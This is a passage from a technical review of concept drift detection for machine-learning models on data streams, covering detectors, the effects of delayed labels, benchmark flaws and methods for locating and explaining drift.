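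With enough data, a test on inputs will detect changes that don't affect the model. If an email provider adds a footer to every message, all five tests may raise an alarm, even if the filter ignores footers. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (2017) attributes this weakness to leaving the classifier out of the test.

The paper's own method, MD3, counts the examples that fall within the classifier's margin, the region near the decision boundary where it is least certain. Adding a footer that the filter ignores doesn't move messages into the margin, but a new kind of mail with both spam-like and legitimate features falls there. A large enough change in the count triggers labelling of some examples to check whether accuracy has fallen. MD3 can miss harmful drift far from the boundary, where the model is confidently wrong.

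L-CODE, from 2019, tracks how much each feature contributes to the model's predictions, so it gives less weight to changes in features that the model barely uses. A neural-network method from 2021 tracks how far examples lie from an imitation of the model's decision boundary. These methods can detect whether a shift affects the predictions, but not whether the new predictions are wrong. That requires labels or an assumption that links inputs to labels. The risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas uses labels to detect harmful shifts, ignoring any rise in expected loss below a chosen tolerance.

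### Confidence, imitation and uncertainty

A model's confidence can estimate the harm from drift without labels, and the estimate is exact as long as the confidence for each kind of input remains correct. Suppose the mailbox filter's confidence is 80% for messages with links and 90% for the rest, which matches its accuracy on each group. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 85%. After the virtual drift, both fall to 81%. After the real drift, average confidence is still 85% but accuracy is 60%, because real drift makes the filter's confidence incorrect. CDBD, from 2013, compares the whole distribution of confidence scores in a batch with a reference distribution from the training data, so it can detect changes that leave the average the same.

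*STUDD* (2021) replaces labels with the predictions of a second model, the student, which learns to imitate the deployed model, the teacher. STUDD records a 0 when the two agree and a 1 when they disagree, and gives this record to an ordinary error-based detector such as the Page-Hinkley test. The student should imitate the teacher less well on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, so a rise in disagreement suggests that the inputs have changed. STUDD misses changes that affect only the labels. If newsletters and invoices exchange labels, for example, the two models continue to agree even though both are now wrong.

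PUDD monitors prediction uncertainty to detect drift before the error rate changes. If the probability that a model gives to the correct label falls from 95% to 60%, the prediction is still right, but something has probably changed. This measure requires the true label, so it gives earlier warning but doesn't solve the problem of missing labels. A detector that has only the model's outputs can measure how spread out the probabilities are, but it has the same limit as input tests. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves this for models that rank shares. If only the relation between inputs and returns changes, no summary of fixed uncertainty scores detects the change better than chance. The paper instead uses outcomes from the part of the forecast period that has already passed.

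### Choosing which examples to label

Labelling a random sample of messages is enough to detect drift, but detection takes longer. The CUSUM detector described earlier needed about 67 labelled messages to detect a rise in errors from 10% to 30%. If a random 1% of messages are labelled, the same detection takes about 6,700 messages.

Active learning aims to get more from each label by choosing which examples an expert labels. These are often the examples the model is least certain about, since their labels are the most useful for adjusting the decision boundary. This can leave large gaps in drift detection, because examples the model is certain about go unchecked. The filter in the newsletter example was certain about every message, so this method would give no reason to check any of them.

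Pham and colleagues' system, CDSeer, instead spreads the labeling across the inputs. It groups the latest examples into clusters, and experts label a few from each, at most about 1% of the window. CDSeer extends these labels to nearby examples and uses the labels to train an inspector model. An ordinary drift detector monitors how often the inspector disagrees with the deployed model. This resembles STUDD, but the inspector learns from true labels, so it can detect real drift even when the inputs stay the same. However, CDSeer assumes that nearby examples share a label, and it can miss drift that affects only part of a cluster.

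On a dataset from the telecommunications company Ericsson, Pham and colleagues report 57.1% better precision than the leading comparable method, with 99% fewer labels. Some of the researchers work at Ericsson, and outsiders can't check the result because the data is private. Experts can also label examples in batches, which is an advantage over the many earlier methods that require individual labels at unpredictable times.

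In some applications, the model's predictions determine which labels arrive. A lender learns whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan. If the applicants its model rejects become more likely to repay, the lender's records won't show it, however many loans it makes to others. To detect this kind of drift, the lender would have to approve a few applicants whom the model rejects.

### What late and missing labels do to detectors

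*A Survey on Semi-supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2023) covers late and missing labels in one framework by treating a missing label as one with an infinite delay. An experiment by Alencar and colleagues shows that the two affect detectors differently.

They used seven types of artificial stream, each with 100,000 examples and drifts at examples 20,000, 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000. The drifts were either abrupt or spread over 500 examples. One experiment withheld 95% to 99% of the labels, and the other supplied all of them, but 1,000 to 10,000 examples late. They tested 16 detector configurations, most of them error-based, repeated each setting 30 times and reported medians. They did not test D3, IBDD or DAWIDD.

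When labels were delayed by 10,000 examples, many error-based detectors still detected drift, but late. On MIXED, a stream with abrupt drift, DDM, ADWIN and the weighted version of HDDM typically raised exactly four alarms, one for each drift. The alarms came 10,010 to 10,075 examples after each drift, so nearly all of the wait was the label delay. By then, half of the new concept's 20,000 examples had passed. In a separate demonstration on another stream with four drifts, delayed labels reduced the accuracy of a Hoeffding tree with ADWIN from 81% to 66%.

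Some of the other detectors raised far too many alarms. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares the ranks of values in two windows, found every drift but raised between about 1,560 and 2,580 alarms per stream. Its settings explain much of this. Alencar and colleagues used windows of ten examples and a 5% threshold, and a test that gives a false alarm one time in twenty will give thousands over 100,000 runs.

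Missing labels hid more drift. With 99% of labels missing, only about 200 remained for each concept. DDM still typically found all four abrupt drifts in the MIXED stream, but in two harder streams, DDM, ADWIN and both versions of HDDM typically found none.

Alencar and colleagues also conclude that missing labels cause many false alarms, but their counts are doubtful. They report a median of 378.5 alarms for DDM on MIXED. Only about 1,000 labels arrived, and DDM was set to wait for 30 results after each reset, so it could have raised at most about 33 separate alarms. Several detectors have close to 100 alarms for each drift found, which is also the average number of examples between labels. The software may have counted each alarm again at every example until the next label arrived.

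STUDD typically found no abrupt drifts on any stream when 99% of labels were missing. The impossibility argument predicts this result on MIXED, because the standard MIXED generator reverses the labels without changing the distribution of inputs. When labels were 10,000 examples late, STUDD found some drifts on two streams, but its alarms came more than 10,000 examples after the change. The alarms probably came then because the late labels had begun to change the teacher, so its predictions differed from the student's.

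The harm from label delay also depends on the kind of drift. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) measured this harm on six real streams, after counting the drifts in each with a Hoeffding tree and ADWIN. Delay made almost no difference on two streams with at most one detected drift each. Among the others, the number of drifts predicted the harm poorly. Delay did more harm per drift on a forest-cover stream with 45 detected drifts than on a network-traffic stream with 64. The paper attributes the difference to how far each drift moves the boundary between classes, though it doesn't measure that movement directly.

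## How reliable are drift detectors, and how are they tested?

Researchers test drift detectors on both artificial and real streams. They generate artificial streams and change the concept at chosen points, so they can count the changes a detector finds, measure its delay and identify its false alarms. With real streams, they usually don't know whether or when the concept changed. Instead, they attach the detector to a classifier, restart the classifier after every alarm, and take a gain in accuracy as evidence that the detector works. Artificial streams may be too simple to predict how a detector will behave in practice, but judging detectors by accuracy on real streams has a more basic flaw.

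### Why better accuracy is weak evidence

The Electricity dataset, one of the field's standard benchmarks, contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia, between 1996 and 1998. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, counted over 40 drift experiments that had used the dataset. The task is to predict whether the price will rise or fall, and the label is "down" 58% of the time. If the labels were independent, a rule that always repeats the last label would be right about 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). The rule ignores the inputs, yet it is right 85% of the time on the actual data because rises and falls come in long runs.

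Žliobaitė then imagined a worthless detector that raises alarms at random. After each alarm, the learner forgets everything and predicts the most common label it has seen since. With no alarms, the learner always predicts "down" and is right 58% of the time. Its accuracy rises as alarms become more frequent, reaching 85%, the same as the last-label rule, when there is an alarm after every record.

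A drift detector can appear to work very well even when there is no drift. Suppose every message in a mailbox has a 50% chance of being spam, but spam comes in runs, so that each label matches the one before it 85% of the time. The distribution never changes. A filter that predicts the most common label in its whole history is right half the time. If it uses only the last three labels, it is right 76% of the time, and if it uses only the last one, 85%. A detector that kept erasing the filter's memory would therefore raise its accuracy by making it rely on recent labels.

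Many methods do worse on Electricity than the last-label rule. Žliobaitė collected 17 accuracies from the literature, and 11 were lower than the rule's. In Žliobaitė's own runs, a classifier with EDDM reached 84.9% and one with DDM reached 82.7%. Both did far better than plain naive Bayes (74.2%) but worse than the rule, so their gains over naive Bayes may not reflect successful detection. Ross and colleagues also found that ECDD raised accuracy on Electricity, but left open whether it was detecting abrupt changes or the build-up of gradual drift. Runs of identical labels could also explain the gain. Researchers still use the dataset. *AIBL* (2026), a paper on a memory-based learner, assesses only the predictions on it because it has no record of true drifts.

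In *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017), Albert Bifet, one of ADWIN's inventors, showed that a procedure that detects no change can improve accuracy when examples depend on their predecessors. He proposed that researchers stop judging detectors by classifiers alone. In *Naïve Approaches to Deal With Concept Drifts* (2020), Almeida, Oliveira and colleagues restarted a Hoeffding tree at random on six real streams. Restarting with a probability of 1% to 4% at each example gave the best accuracy on Electricity, a forest-cover stream and a stream of poker hands, while never restarting was best on airline delays and Nebraska weather. Successive labels were more closely related in the first three streams (0.38 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1) than in the last two (0.15 and 0.26). But random restarts also helped on an artificial stream with real drift, so a gain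 from restarting doesn't show whether the cause was drift or the relation between successive labels.

Accuracy can also improve while drift continues. In an experiment from *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018), the true boundary between two classes rotates at a constant speed, and the model's error falls as the model catches up.

Komorniczak (2026), in *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?*, compared classification accuracy with detection quality on 500 artificial streams of 100,000 examples, each with 3 to 25 abrupt drifts. A simulated detector raised alarms at random, and the classifier was rebuilt only at those alarms. Higher accuracy went with fewer missed drifts, but also with more false alarms and with alarms further from the nearest drift. This is partly due to the design, since a random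 detector that raises more alarms will tend to miss fewer drifts and raise more false alarms. With two of the seven stream generators, drift barely affected accuracy, so accuracy was almost useless for judging detection.

### The window dilemma

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that drift detection is ill-posed. Their first argument is that a detector can't observe the distribution at a single moment. It has to estimate the distribution from a window of examples, and the result depends on how it divides that window.

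In their example, a value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, while its mean climbs in steps from 0 to 10 over 100 units of time. The detector should compare the first distribution with the last. If it splits the window after the first 10 units, the older part describes the starting distribution accurately, but the newer part mixes nine means and has a standard deviation of about 2.8. If it splits in the middle, both parts have a standard deviation of about 1.7 and overlap much more than the first and last distributions do. Wherever the split falls between two steps, the averages of the two parts differ by 5, half the true change.

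The second argument is that nobody can check most alarms on real streams, because there is no record of when drift occurred. Researchers rely on accuracy instead, but Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that better accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for successful detection.

The bell-curve example shows that windows can give a poor estimate of the size and course of a drift, but not that they invent one, because the mean really moves and every split reveals a difference. (Gower-Winter and colleagues say they are not commenting on whether a detector would raise an alarm here.) If the distribution never changes, only chance can make two windows differ, and a detector with a controlled false alarm rate allows for that as long as the examples are independent. The claim that windows create drift is therefore most convincing for streams with long runs of related examples, where the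 usual calculation underestimates how far two windows can differ by chance. The second argument is sound for most real streams, but it is only an objection to how researchers test detectors, since a detector can be right about a change that nobody can confirm.

### Do detectors improve predictions?

Gower-Winter and colleagues also compared methods on 11 real or partly real streams of 1,600 to 581,012 examples each. They combined DDM, ADWIN, D3 and IBDD with naive Bayes and with a Hoeffding tree, and restarted the model after each alarm. They chose D3 and IBDD because these did best in Lukats and colleagues' 2025 benchmark of label-free detectors. In that benchmark, detectors that raised more alarms also tended to perform better, up to a point, so frequent retraining may explain part of their success.

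The alternatives included Adaptive Random Forest and two ordinary random forests with no drift detection. Both ordinary forests were rebuilt at fixed intervals, one from all past data and the other from only the latest batch. The table gives each method's median rank (lower is better) over the 11 streams and its accuracy on four of them.

| Method | Median rank | Electricity | Forest cover | Insects, abrupt drift | Weather |
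|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive Random Forest | 2 | 88.3% | 89.4% | 71.4% | 78.1% |
| Forest, all past data | 3 | 78.2% | 78.7% | 63.2% | 79.1% |
| Forest, recent data | 4 | 81.9% | 78.1% | 69.8% | 72.1% |
| Hoeffding tree with D3 | 9 | 86.4% | 85.7% | 59.4% | 72.2% |
| Hoeffding tree with DDM | 9 | 86.1% | 85.3% | 60.5% | 71.4% |
| Hoeffding tree with ADWIN | 12 | 83.9% | 79.0% | 61.3% | 70.6% |
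| Hoeffding tree alone | 13 | 80.2% | 79.7% | 54.9% | 72.6% |
| Hoeffding tree, scheduled restarts | 13 | 86.0% | 87.3% | 40.0% | 72.6% |
| Last label | 22 | 84.8% | 91.4% | 25.0% | 68.1% |

No combination of a detector and a restarted model had a median rank better than 9. Another online forest, which has no drift detector, shared third place.

Adaptive Random Forest had one advantage in that it could learn from each example immediately, while the ordinary forests had to wait for the next rebuild, 50 to 5,000 examples later. When Gower-Winter and colleagues put it on the same schedule, its accuracy fell from 88.3% to 81.1% on Electricity and from 89.4% to 69.7% on forest cover. At least one ordinary forest then beat it on each of the 11 streams. They conclude that the choice of classifier often matters more than whether it responds to drift, and ask what a detector is for if keeping the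 data and retraining works best.

The experiment doesn't support such a broad conclusion, because neither ordinary forest won on every stream. On the equal schedule, the forest trained on all past data lost to Adaptive Random Forest on three streams, and the forest trained only on recent data lost to it on four. The three were Electricity and two insect streams named for the abrupt and incremental drift they contain. On those three, the forest trained on recent data beat the one trained on all past data, so forgetting did help where drift is best documented. An operator would still need a way to find out which kind of stream they have.

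The experiment also tested the detectors only with simple models, so it can't show whether alarms would help a forest. Comparing versions of the same model is fairer. On the abrupt insect stream, restarting the Hoeffding tree every 60 examples cut its accuracy from 54.9% to 40.0%, while restarting it after ADWIN's alarms raised it to 61.3%. Sixty examples are very few for a tree to learn to distinguish six classes, and a longer interval might have worked better. All the methods ran with default settings, which may also have worsened some detectors' results.

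Retraining on everything also takes a lot of memory and computation. On the forest-cover stream, it means storing up to 581,012 examples and rebuilding the forest about 116 times, on about 34 million training rows in total. Strict stream learning is meant for operators who don't have the memory or computing power for this, and those who do may well prefer to retrain.

Accuracy overstates how well some of the methods perform. On an ozone stream, Adaptive Random Forest is right 92.3% of the time, the same as always predicting the most common class. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 3.9 out of 100 on that stream. When the methods are ranked by kappa instead, the forests still lead, but the best detector combination moves from rank 9 to rank 7.

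None of these figures measures how good the alarms are, which is what matters in monitoring. Gower-Winter and colleagues want methods that show where and how the data changed, and they don't call detection pointless.

### How good are the alarms?

A detector's alarms can only be scored on data where the change points are known. The usual measures are the share of drifts missed, the mean delay in detecting a drift, and the mean time between false alarms, which is closely related to the average run length. No single measure is enough, because a detector that raises an alarm after every example misses no drifts and has no delay, despite its constant false alarms.

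In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial drift into seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift. They then picked a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through and altered the examples after it in one of four ways: removing examples with high values of one feature, reordering the features, removing many examples of one class, or giving one class the label of another. They repeated each test 50 times with a Hoeffding tree. For abrupt drift, an alarm counted as correct if it came within a set number of examples of the drift, from 500 to 2,500 depending on the dataset.

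The table shows average F1 scores for abrupt drift. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of alarms that are correct and recall is the share of drifts detected. SEED is related to ADWIN and compares blocks of results, GMA uses a moving average, and ABCD can monitor either errors or inputs.

| Detector | High values removed | Features reordered | One class reduced | One class relabelled |
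|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| STEPD | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| ADWIN | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| ABCD, errors | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ABCD, inputs | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| STUDD | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| GMA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| DDM | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Random alarms provide a baseline for these scores. On average, the period in which an alarm counts as correct covers about 5.5% of a stream, so a detector that fires constantly would have a precision of about 0.055, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of about 0.10. Page-Hinkley and ECDD had lower F1 scores than this on every kind of abrupt drift, mostly because they raised few or no alarms. GMA behaved almost like a detector that fires constantly, with a recall of at least 0.97 and a precision of 0.05 to 0.08.

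An F1 score of 0.4 is less bad than it looks, because it can result from only a few false alarms, which many operators could tolerate. For example, a detector with an average run length of 10,000 examples between false alarms will raise about three in the 30,000 examples before a drift. Even if it then detects the drift promptly, its precision is only 0.25 and its F1 score 0.4.

Gradual drift was harder to detect. SEED's average recall for a relabelled class was still 0.59, but its precision was 0.23, so more than three-quarters of its alarms were false.

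When ABCD monitored inputs, it detected nearly every reordering but no relabelled classes, as expected for a detector that doesn't use labels. The lack of labels doesn't explain why it also missed every reduced class, since removing examples of one class normally changes the mix of inputs too.

The choice of classifier made a large difference. On the Electricity dataset with a relabelled class, Page-Hinkley scored 0.02 with a Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with a boosted ensemble, tying for second place with the latter. This is hard to reconcile with Cerqueira and colleagues' conclusion that Page-Hinkley is ineffective however it is configured. They also shuffled the data, which removes the runs of related examples that can cause false alarms, so detectors may do worse on data in its original order.

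*Are Concept Drift Detectors Reliable Alarming Systems?* (Poenaru-Olaru, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) kept the data in its original order and used drifts whose dates are known from outside evidence. On 2 May 1997, a reform allowed wholesale electricity sales between New South Wales and neighbouring regions, and three inputs in the Electricity data that had been constant began to vary. ADWIN raised an alarm for the right week and none before it, and DDM did the same with three of five classifiers. EDDM and both versions of HDDM raised alarms in every earlier test week too. Of 16 label-free configurations, 14 did the same, one raised no alarm, and one was exactly right.

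This test is less informative than it sounds, partly because the test period began in mid-April, only about two weeks before the drift. It is also unclear what caused the correct alarms. A decision tree can't have learned to use an input that was constant in its training data, so something other than the change in that input must have raised its errors that week. On a stream of airline delays, where the drift was the start of the weekend, ADWIN with naive Bayes had the best result, but it still raised a false alarm on one of the two days before the weekend.

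Scores from different tests are hard to compare. On SEA, an artificial stream with abrupt drift, ADWIN detected every drift without delay or false alarms in a test by Poenaru-Olaru and colleagues, but had an F1 score of 0.04 in one by Cerqueira and colleagues. The first test used a fixed classifier and two batches without drift, while the second scored each alarm and used a classifier that kept learning.

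Khan and Sadaoui knew the change points in their six artificial streams, so they could have counted missed drifts and false alarms, but they reported only AUC for all 15 methods. Nine of the 11 single-model detectors scored exactly 0.75 on Electricity with both naive Bayes and a Hoeffding tree, so AUC hardly distinguishes them. On the MIXED stream with abrupt drift, most scored between 0.50 and 0.57. The labels in that stream reverse at each drift, so a model that learned the first concept and never adapted would also score about 0.5. Counts of missed drifts and false alarms would have shown whether the detectors missed the drifts or the models failed to recover after the alarms.

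### What a sound test has to report

A sound test measures missed drifts, detection delay and false alarms separately, and specifies how long after a drift an alarm still counts as correct. It also needs enough data without drift. If a detector raises no alarm in n such examples, and false alarms come at a constant rate, one can be 95% confident only that its average run length, the average number of examples before a false alarm, is at least about n/3. Two weeks of half-hourly electricity records contain 672 examples, so raising no false alarms on them supports an average run length of only about 224.

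Researchers should report results separately for each kind of drift and each classifier, because an average can hide that a detector always misses changed labels. Results also depend on the detector's settings. Cerqueira and colleagues tuned each detector on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, so that the settings were not fitted to the test data. This tuning improved most detectors.

Researchers who also report accuracy need to compare the detector with the last-label rule and with scheduled and random restarts. The most useful control restarts the model at random times, as many times as the detector does, so any advantage the detector still has must come from the timing of its alarms. Every method should receive labels after the same delay, update equally often and have the same storage limits. Otherwise, researchers should report the extra resources used.

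## Which features and which regions of the data have changed?

An operator can seldom tell what to do from a drift alarm alone, even if the alarm is prompt and correct. Suppose a detector signals drift in the pressure of a city's water pipes. The cause may be a failed sensor, which should be replaced, or a burst pipe, which should be repaired. It may also be a football match that has changed when people use water, in which case the pipes need no attention.

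To choose between these responses, the operator needs to know more than when the change happened. A distance between the old and new distributions measures how large it was. Drift localization identifies where in the data it happened, such as which kinds of example became more common, became rarer or changed labels. The data alone can rarely show why it happened, but knowing where narrows down the possible causes. For example, if one sensor's readings shift while its neighbours' readings don't, that sensor is probably faulty.

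### The drift locus

*Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) precisely defines where drift occurs. A region L of the data space is a drift locus if the total probability of L and the distribution of the examples outside L both stay the same over time. The whole space always qualifies, so the useful region is the minimal drift locus, which lies inside every other drift locus (ignoring differences of probability zero). It is unique, and it is empty exactly when there is no drift.

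With two periods, this means that every kind of example outside L is as common after the change as before. Probabilities add up to 1, so if one kind of example becomes more common, another must become rarer, and both belong to the locus. In the mailbox's virtual drift, messages with links grew from 50% to 90% of the mail, so those without links shrank from 50% to 10%. The minimal drift locus is therefore the entire mailbox, even if the people who send messages without links did nothing new, so we can't tell from the locus whose behaviour caused the change.

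One can locate real drift by treating the label as another feature. In the mailbox's real drift, spam with links fell from 40% to 15% of all mail, and legitimate messages with links rose from 10% to 35%. The locus is all messages with links. Their total share stayed at 50%, so the locus would be empty without labels.

### Comparing cells

A simple way to find where the data has changed is to divide the data space into cells and compare how many old and new examples fall in each. A kdq-tree creates these cells by halving the space along one feature, then halving each part along the next, until the cells are small or contain few examples.

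Two yes-or-no features, whether a message has an attachment and whether it has a link, divide the data into four cells. Suppose an operator compares 1,000 old messages with 1,000 new ones, and the only change is that some people who send attachments have started to add a link. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the cell's true share had stayed the same.

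| Message contains | Old count | New count | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 425 | 390 | 0.11 |
| Link only | 270 | 315 | 0.027 |
| Attachment only | 205 | 150 | 0.001 |
| Both | 100 | 145 | 0.002 |

At the usual 5% threshold, three cells seem to have changed, including the one for messages with only a link, where the difference is due to chance. The Bonferroni correction for four tests lowers the threshold to 1.25%, and only the two attachment cells still count as changed, which is correct. Their combined count changed only slightly, from 305 to 295, as expected if they form a drift locus.

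Testing one feature at a time would have shown the operator that links had become more common, but not that the increase came from messages with attachments. The number of messages with links rose from 370 to 460, a highly significant increase, while the number with attachments hardly changed.

The method becomes less effective as the number of features grows. Ten yes-or-no features create 1,024 cells, so each would contain on average about one old and one new message, far too few to pass a corrected threshold of 0.00005. Larger cells contain more examples but can hide changes. If a cell covers two groups, and one grows by as much as the other shrinks, the cell's count stays the same. In *Learning Unbiased Cluster Descriptors for Interpretable Imbalanced Concept Drift Detection*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also object that the cells of such trees may not match any natural grouping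 of the data.

If labels are available and the model is a decision tree, its leaves already partition the data. The operator can compare each leaf's error rate before and after the alarm, much as the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree monitors its nodes with ADWIN. After the mailbox's real drift, the error rate rises from 20% to 70% in the leaf for messages with links and stays at 10% in the other leaf. This comparison can also find the severe drift in one company's invoices that barely changed the overall error rate. If those invoices have their own leaf, the drift is obvious after a few dozen of them. But the comparison misses changes that leave each leaf's error rate the same, such as a large increase in the number of invoices.

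### Guessing an example's date

A classifier that guesses whether an example is old or new can also show where the drift is, though D3 uses it only to raise an alarm. The method needs a change point, which normally comes from a drift detector, and a classifier that estimates the probability that an example is new. Where nothing has changed, the features don't help to tell whether an example is old or new, so this probability should equal the overall share of new examples. Where it differs, the example belongs to the drift locus.

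Bayes' theorem explains why this works. The probability that an example x is new, divided by the overall share of new examples, equals the frequency of x among new examples divided by its frequency in all the data. A perfect date classifier would therefore capture every difference between the two distributions.

In the four-cell example, half of all messages are new. From the counts, a classifier would estimate that 48% of messages with neither feature are new, 54% of those with only a link, 42% of those with only an attachment and 59% of those with both. To decide which of these estimates differ enough from 50% to matter, Hinder and colleagues use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence is 0.012 and 0.017 in the two cells with attachments and at most 0.003 in the others, so a threshold of 0.01 gives the same answer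 as the corrected tests. In practice, the user has to choose the threshold without knowing the answer. The method also leaves each example out of the training data before estimating its date, because a flexible model could otherwise memorize the date. Doing this exactly requires training one model per example.

If the data change continuously, a single change point makes little sense, and the drift locus may cover the whole space. Drift segmentation instead groups examples by when they tend to occur. One version trains a decision tree to predict each example's arrival time, its square and higher powers, and treats each leaf as a segment. The powers help distinguish groups with similar average dates. For example, mail that arrives only in January and December has about the same average date as mail that arrives only in midsummer, but a different average squared date.

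### Features that induce drift and features that follow

When many features change together, an operator wants to know which ones account for the rest. Hinder, Jakob and Hammer (2020), in *Analysis of Drifting Features*, give the example of a closed cylinder of gas. Heating it raises both the temperature and the pressure but doesn't change the relation between them, so the change in temperature explains the change in pressure. Temperature is a drift-inducing feature, and pressure is what they call a faithfully drifting feature, because its change follows from the change in temperature.

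Formally, a set of features induces the drift if, once their values are known, the distribution of all the other features is the same at every time. The set is minimal if no smaller set within it also induces the drift. A feature is drift-inducing if it belongs to a minimal set, and faithfully drifting if it drifts but belongs to none. When every combination of values is possible, there is exactly one minimal set. The idealized cylinder doesn't meet this condition, because pressure and temperature determine each other exactly, so both count as drift-inducing. If the pressure also varied somewhat at random, only temperature would count.

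A feature can also be drift-inducing when its own distribution stays the same. In the mailbox's real drift, half of all messages contain links both before and after. But the share of messages with links that are spam changes, and the share of spam that contains a link falls from 89% to 75%. Neither link nor label can explain the other's change, so both are drift-inducing.

Ranking features one at a time fails when only the correlation between them has changed. In the earlier example, links and attachments each appeared in half of all messages but stopped appearing together. This ranking would put both at the bottom, although a date classifier that considers both can date every message correctly. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values among the examples and measures how much the classifier's accuracy falls. Shuffling either feature here reduces accuracy from 100% to 50%, so both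 rank at the top. Permutation importance can detect such a change only if the classifier can learn combinations of features.

Such changes are still hard to find in practice. *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* tested whether permutation importance ranks altered features highest, using streams of 1,000 examples in which one to five features changed partway through. With a random forest, the method perfectly ranked a single feature that had been shifted by a large fixed amount (AUC 1.00). Shuffling a feature's values leaves its own distribution unchanged but breaks its relation to the other features. In that test, the AUC was 0.84 for the random forest and 0.59 for a neural network, where 0.5 is chance. In a simulated water network with two sensor faults, an incremental version of the method identified the right sensors, with some delay.

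Separating inducing features from followers is harder still. Hinder, Jakob and Hammer tested two methods on six artificial networks of 25 features, where they knew each feature's true type. A method based on independence tests identified the features without drift almost perfectly, but its F1 score for inducing features ranged from 0.46 to 0.81. A faster method based on random forests did worse overall on every network. Nobody knows which features induce the drift in the Electricity dataset, so there they ran a very easy test, adding two columns of random noise and confirming that both methods classed them as not drifting.

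### Showing the change through examples

A list of changed features is hard to interpret for images, where each feature is a single pixel. *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder and Hammer, 2020) instead shows a typical example from one period beside its counterfactual, which is an example from the other period that resembles it as closely as possible.

To choose typical examples, the method uses a date classifier to score how well each example identifies its period. The score is 1 minus the entropy of the estimated dates, scaled to run from 0 for an example equally likely in every period to 1 for an example that occurs in only one. With two periods, an example that is 80% likely to be new scores about 0.28. The method favours examples that are both common and easy to date, groups them into clusters and picks a representative of each. It then matches the representatives with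 examples from the other period to minimise the total distance between paired examples.

Hinder and Hammer tried this on images of handwritten digits in which 1 and 3 disappeared, 7 and 8 appeared, and 4 stayed throughout. The method picked out only the four digits that had changed, and tended to pair 1 with 7 and 3 with 8. On the Electricity data, it linked the market reform of May 1997 to two features, demand in the state of Victoria and electricity transfers between states. The digit pairs can mislead, because a 1 looks like a 7 but doesn't turn into one. If newsletters vanish from a mailbox and phishing messages appear, the method may pair them too, and an operator could easily conclude that the newsletters had become fraudulent.

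Model-based explanation generalizes the idea, because once a date classifier has learned the difference between two periods, any technique for explaining a classifier can explain the drift. In a test with photographs, Hinder and colleagues replaced red foxes with grey ones in a stream that also contained dogs, cats, hamsters and wolves. The counterfactual image showed a fox with different fur in nearly the same pose, which made clear that the foxes had changed colour rather than disappeared. Highlighting the fox as relevant would not have distinguished these two possibilities. But the network that generated the images had been trained on labelled classes of animal, and the test swapped one class for another. Hinder and colleagues doubt that the method would work as well for changes that don't match such classes.

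*Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (Stępka and Stefanowski, 2025) presents a method for explaining how the prediction model changes. For each group of similar examples, the method finds one shared change to the features that would flip the model's prediction. For a group of blocked newsletters, the change might be removing the link. After an alarm, the learner trains a new model, and the method compares the groups and their shared changes under the old and new models.

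In one test on artificial data, two clusters exchanged labels while the inputs stayed where they were. The average position of class 0 moved from (0.5, 0.2) to (0.8, 0.5), which could suggest that the examples had moved. The old and new models disagreed on about half of all examples, and on every example in the two affected clusters. The shared changes that flip a prediction almost reversed direction. Stępka and Stefanowski treat this reversal and the movement of groups between classes as conclusive evidence that the data had been relabelled rather than moved. However, they compared only averages within each class. Comparing the inputs without their labels would have shown no change. Combined with the models' disagreement, that result would already have pointed to new labels.

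The method was more useful in another test, where one cluster disappeared. The two models still agreed on all the data, but the list of groups showed which cluster was missing. All the tests used artificial data with clearly separated clusters, and Stępka and Stefanowski expect the method to work less well on data without them.

These explanations are meant to help people respond to drift, so the most relevant test is whether people make better decisions with them. None of the three papers reports such a test. They show that a method can recover a change the researchers planted, which is necessary but doesn't show whether an operator would understand the result.

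### Rules and small clusters

Rules can be easier to check than pairs of images. *Explaining Concept Drift via Neuro-Symbolic Rules* (Basci, Greco and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules from an image network. A concept extractor uses the network's internal activations to estimate which attributes from a list, such as a beard, lipstick or earrings, appear in an image. A decision tree then learns to reproduce the network's predictions from these attributes, and each path through the tree becomes a rule.

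Basci and colleagues trained a network to predict gender from photographs that included no men with earrings, then tested it only on photographs of such men. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 89%. They extracted rules from the network in the form of a decision tree that asks about a fixed list of attributes. With at most five levels of questions, the tree matched about 90% of the network's predictions. One rule classified a person with a beard, earrings and no lipstick as not male, which shows the operator what the network had learned wrongly and which photographs to add to the training data. The rules can't reveal a change that involves an unlisted attribute. Basci and colleagues describe the experiment as preliminary.

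Zhang and colleagues designed a system called ICD3 to find drift in small groups within unlabelled data. It divides the data into many small clusters, merges those that are densely connected, and trains a separate classifier to learn the boundary of each resulting cluster. When new data arrive, ICD3 checks each cluster separately so that a large cluster can't hide a change in a small one. It reports drift in a cluster if more than 20% of that cluster's examples fall outside the old boundary.

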